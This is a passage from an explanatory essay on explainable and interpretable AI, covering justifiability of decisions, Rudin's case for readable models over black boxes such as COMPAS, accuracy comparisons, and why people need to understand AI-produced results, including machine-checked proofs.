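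Cinà and colleagues hope, more modestly, that clinicians who see odd reasons in individual cases will report them and so expose a fault that affects many patients. They expect this to work better with health records than with images. A clinician knows what it means if a system stresses a patient's glucose level, but if it highlights a kidney on a scan, nobody can be sure that it has recognised a kidney.

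A system that makes reliable predictions may still not benefit patients. For example, one that predicts deaths very accurately may save nobody if doctors cannot act on the predictions. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an editorial, lists accurate prediction and benefit to patients as different properties and warns against taking evidence of one as evidence of the other. It also calls for tests at other sites and on future patients.

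### Reasons that people can dispute

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that people can trust a model they don't understand if it is reliable and also *justifiable*, meaning roughly that there is an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes benefits and harms. They imagine a simple, fully transparent formula for allocating donated organs that weighs all the proper factors but also marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. Patients who understood this formula would trust it less.

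Babic and colleagues distinguish the reason that moved someone to act from the reason that justifies the act. Methods such as LIME are meant to supply the first kind but supply at most the second, since they construct an account that fits the output. Babic and colleagues think the second kind is the one that matters, and draw a comparison with American appeal courts. An appeal judge checks for errors and whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, rather than trying to discover the trial judge's true motives.

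The comparison works for a policy, such as the rule for allocating organs, but less well for one person's case, because an appeal court has a record of the facts the trial judge relied on. If a lender refuses 1,000 people and 95% of its refusals are right, fifty of those people should have had the loan. The lender's policy may be entirely justifiable, but that doesn't give any of the fifty a way to find the error in their own case. So neither reliability nor a good general justification is enough for contesting a decision.

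### Models that are readable from the start

Anyone who needs both accuracy and reasons might not have to choose between them if they use a model that people can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions need such models and that post hoc explanations are no substitute. An explanation that always agreed with the original model would make that model unnecessary. If the explanation agrees only 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and nobody knows which cases those are.

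This argument is convincing for explanations that imitate the whole model with a simpler one, but not for all explanations. For example, anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual explanation by running the altered case.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Rudin reports that a model with three rules is equally accurate. This simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three.

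COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). The system also ignores how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. The three rules ignore it too, but a judge could see that at a glance. A defendant could also see that the rules treat a man of 19 differently from a woman of 19, and object.

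Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy necessarily falls as models become easier to read, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again. Its most accurate models were simple.

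Recent comparisons mostly support Rudin, though some find that readable models are less accurate. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), a readable model scored 0.843 and the best opaque one 0.844. The readable model took a tenth of a second to score 88,413 people, while the opaque one took about 19 minutes.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a larger gap, measured by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The opaque model scored 0.917 and a readable one 0.900, so the readable model would rank 17 more pairs wrongly in every thousand. A predictor built from SHAP explanations of the opaque model reached 0.895. The paper concludes that an opaque model with explanations can be a good tradeoff, since it keeps the accuracy and conveys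 nearly as much as the readable model would. This conclusion holds on average, so it doesn't assure an applicant that the explanation of their own refusal is faithful.

A mixed design that relies on readable rules only where they are most certain may limit the loss in performance. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) describes a system for allocating kidneys from deceased donors, in which readable rules settled 93.5% of cases and left the rest unresolved. The system's average decision cost was 9.1% higher than an opaque model's. Most of the increase came from cases where the rules were less certain, and there was almost no increase where they were most certain.

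Readable models can take more work to develop. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. Methods that search for especially compact models took much longer to train. For sorting cases into two classes, such as repay or default, no method was consistently best and the characteristics of a dataset did not predict which would work best, so a bank would have to try several. Rudin adds that readable models are harder to make money from, because a company can hardly charge for each prediction if the customer can apply the model's three rules without it.

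The case for readable models is weaker for text and images, where Babic and colleagues consider them hard to build. Rudin thinks that image models can have some readable structure without losing accuracy, but they are still much harder to read than a list of three rules. A lender that scores forms therefore has little excuse for an opaque model, while a hospital that reads scans may have to choose between readability and accuracy.

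### When AI also checks the work

Most of the replies so far assume that the system makes mistakes that people might catch or dispute. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) considers tasks in which AI produces and checks results more reliably alone than with human help. It gives four reasons to want people to understand things, three of which hold even if nobody ever has to correct the AI.

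*Effective action* is the exception, since the need to find and repair faults shrinks as AI improves, though it also includes applying a result in a new situation. *Reflective agency* is deciding what to pursue. Someone who understands where two careers would lead may change their mind about which one they want. *Collective governance* concerns choices people make together, including who has the authority to decide and who answers for the result. *Epistemic value* is the worth of understanding something for its own sake. Even if an AI understands a subject, that doesn't give anyone else the same understanding.

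In one of their hypothetical cases, a community chooses between energy plans using AI forecasts that are good enough for the purpose. At first the residents favour the plan with the highest output, but after exploring what it would do to the land, some may prefer another. They would change their minds without anyone correcting a forecast, and they would still have to make the choice themselves if the forecasts were better.

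Somebody also has to answer for the plan. Zhu and colleagues argue that accountable people need understanding suited to their responsibility, along with evidence and the power to act. An organisation that had a duty to obtain the knowledge can't excuse itself by saying it didn't understand. They accept that future institutions may divide responsibility differently, so accountability is a less permanent reason for explanation than curiosity.

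The residents need an explanation of the plans, and a SHAP chart of the forecasting model would hardly help them. Zhu and colleagues themselves say that a person can understand a phenomenon without knowing how an AI computed its results, provided there is evidence that the results describe the phenomenon. Their argument therefore gives little support to a general demand that AI systems reveal their workings.

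### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics already comes close to this case. A proof checker is a program that checks whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from what came before. If an AI writes the proof and the checker accepts it, the theorem holds, and a human referee would add little assurance. Somebody should still read the formal statement to make sure it matches the theorem people intended.

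On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts with supporting proof files. According to Zhu and colleagues, winners of the Fields Medal, a top mathematics prize, had already cautioned that using mathematical problems to benchmark AI can put solutions ahead of understanding. The Association for Human Mathematics responded to the release by calling for a "return to a vision of science that centers human understanding".

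An engineer who only needs to know that the theorem is true can rely on the checker's result. A mathematician has to know how the proof works to use its method on another problem or to decide which question to ask next. Others are simply curious, and Zhu and colleagues use the study of an AI-generated proof as their example of epistemic value. None of these people needs to know what happened inside the network that found the proof.

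STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, requires each paper submitted to its 2027 edition to come with a video in which an author explains the work. The programme committee's reason is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The video gives readers an explanation and puts some pressure on authors to understand their own results.

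An author could pass this test by rehearsing a script that an AI wrote. Zhu and colleagues warn that rehearsed answers can be mistaken for understanding, and they propose asking people to reason about unfamiliar cases. A conference could ask an author which step of the proof would fail without a certain assumption. That would be harder to prepare for, but it would take far more of the reviewers' time.

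Learning also takes time, and AI may finish its work long before people understand it. Zhu and colleagues suggest separating the work from the learning. For example, an automated repair to a computer service could go live at once, while an engineer reconstructs the fault in a practice copy. Zhu and colleagues concede that urgent work may then postpone the learning indefinitely, and that greater understanding doesn't justify every sacrifice. People may also reasonably delegate, or rely on a colleague who understands the part they don't.

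The proposal has no experimental support yet, because Zhu and colleagues tried it only on two invented cases and judged the results themselves. The research they cite on learning is mixed. In one study of school mathematics, students who had used AI without restrictions did worse when they later worked alone. In another study, a carefully structured AI tutor helped students learn. So an AI that gives correct answers may leave people understanding less, unless its designers build it to teach them.
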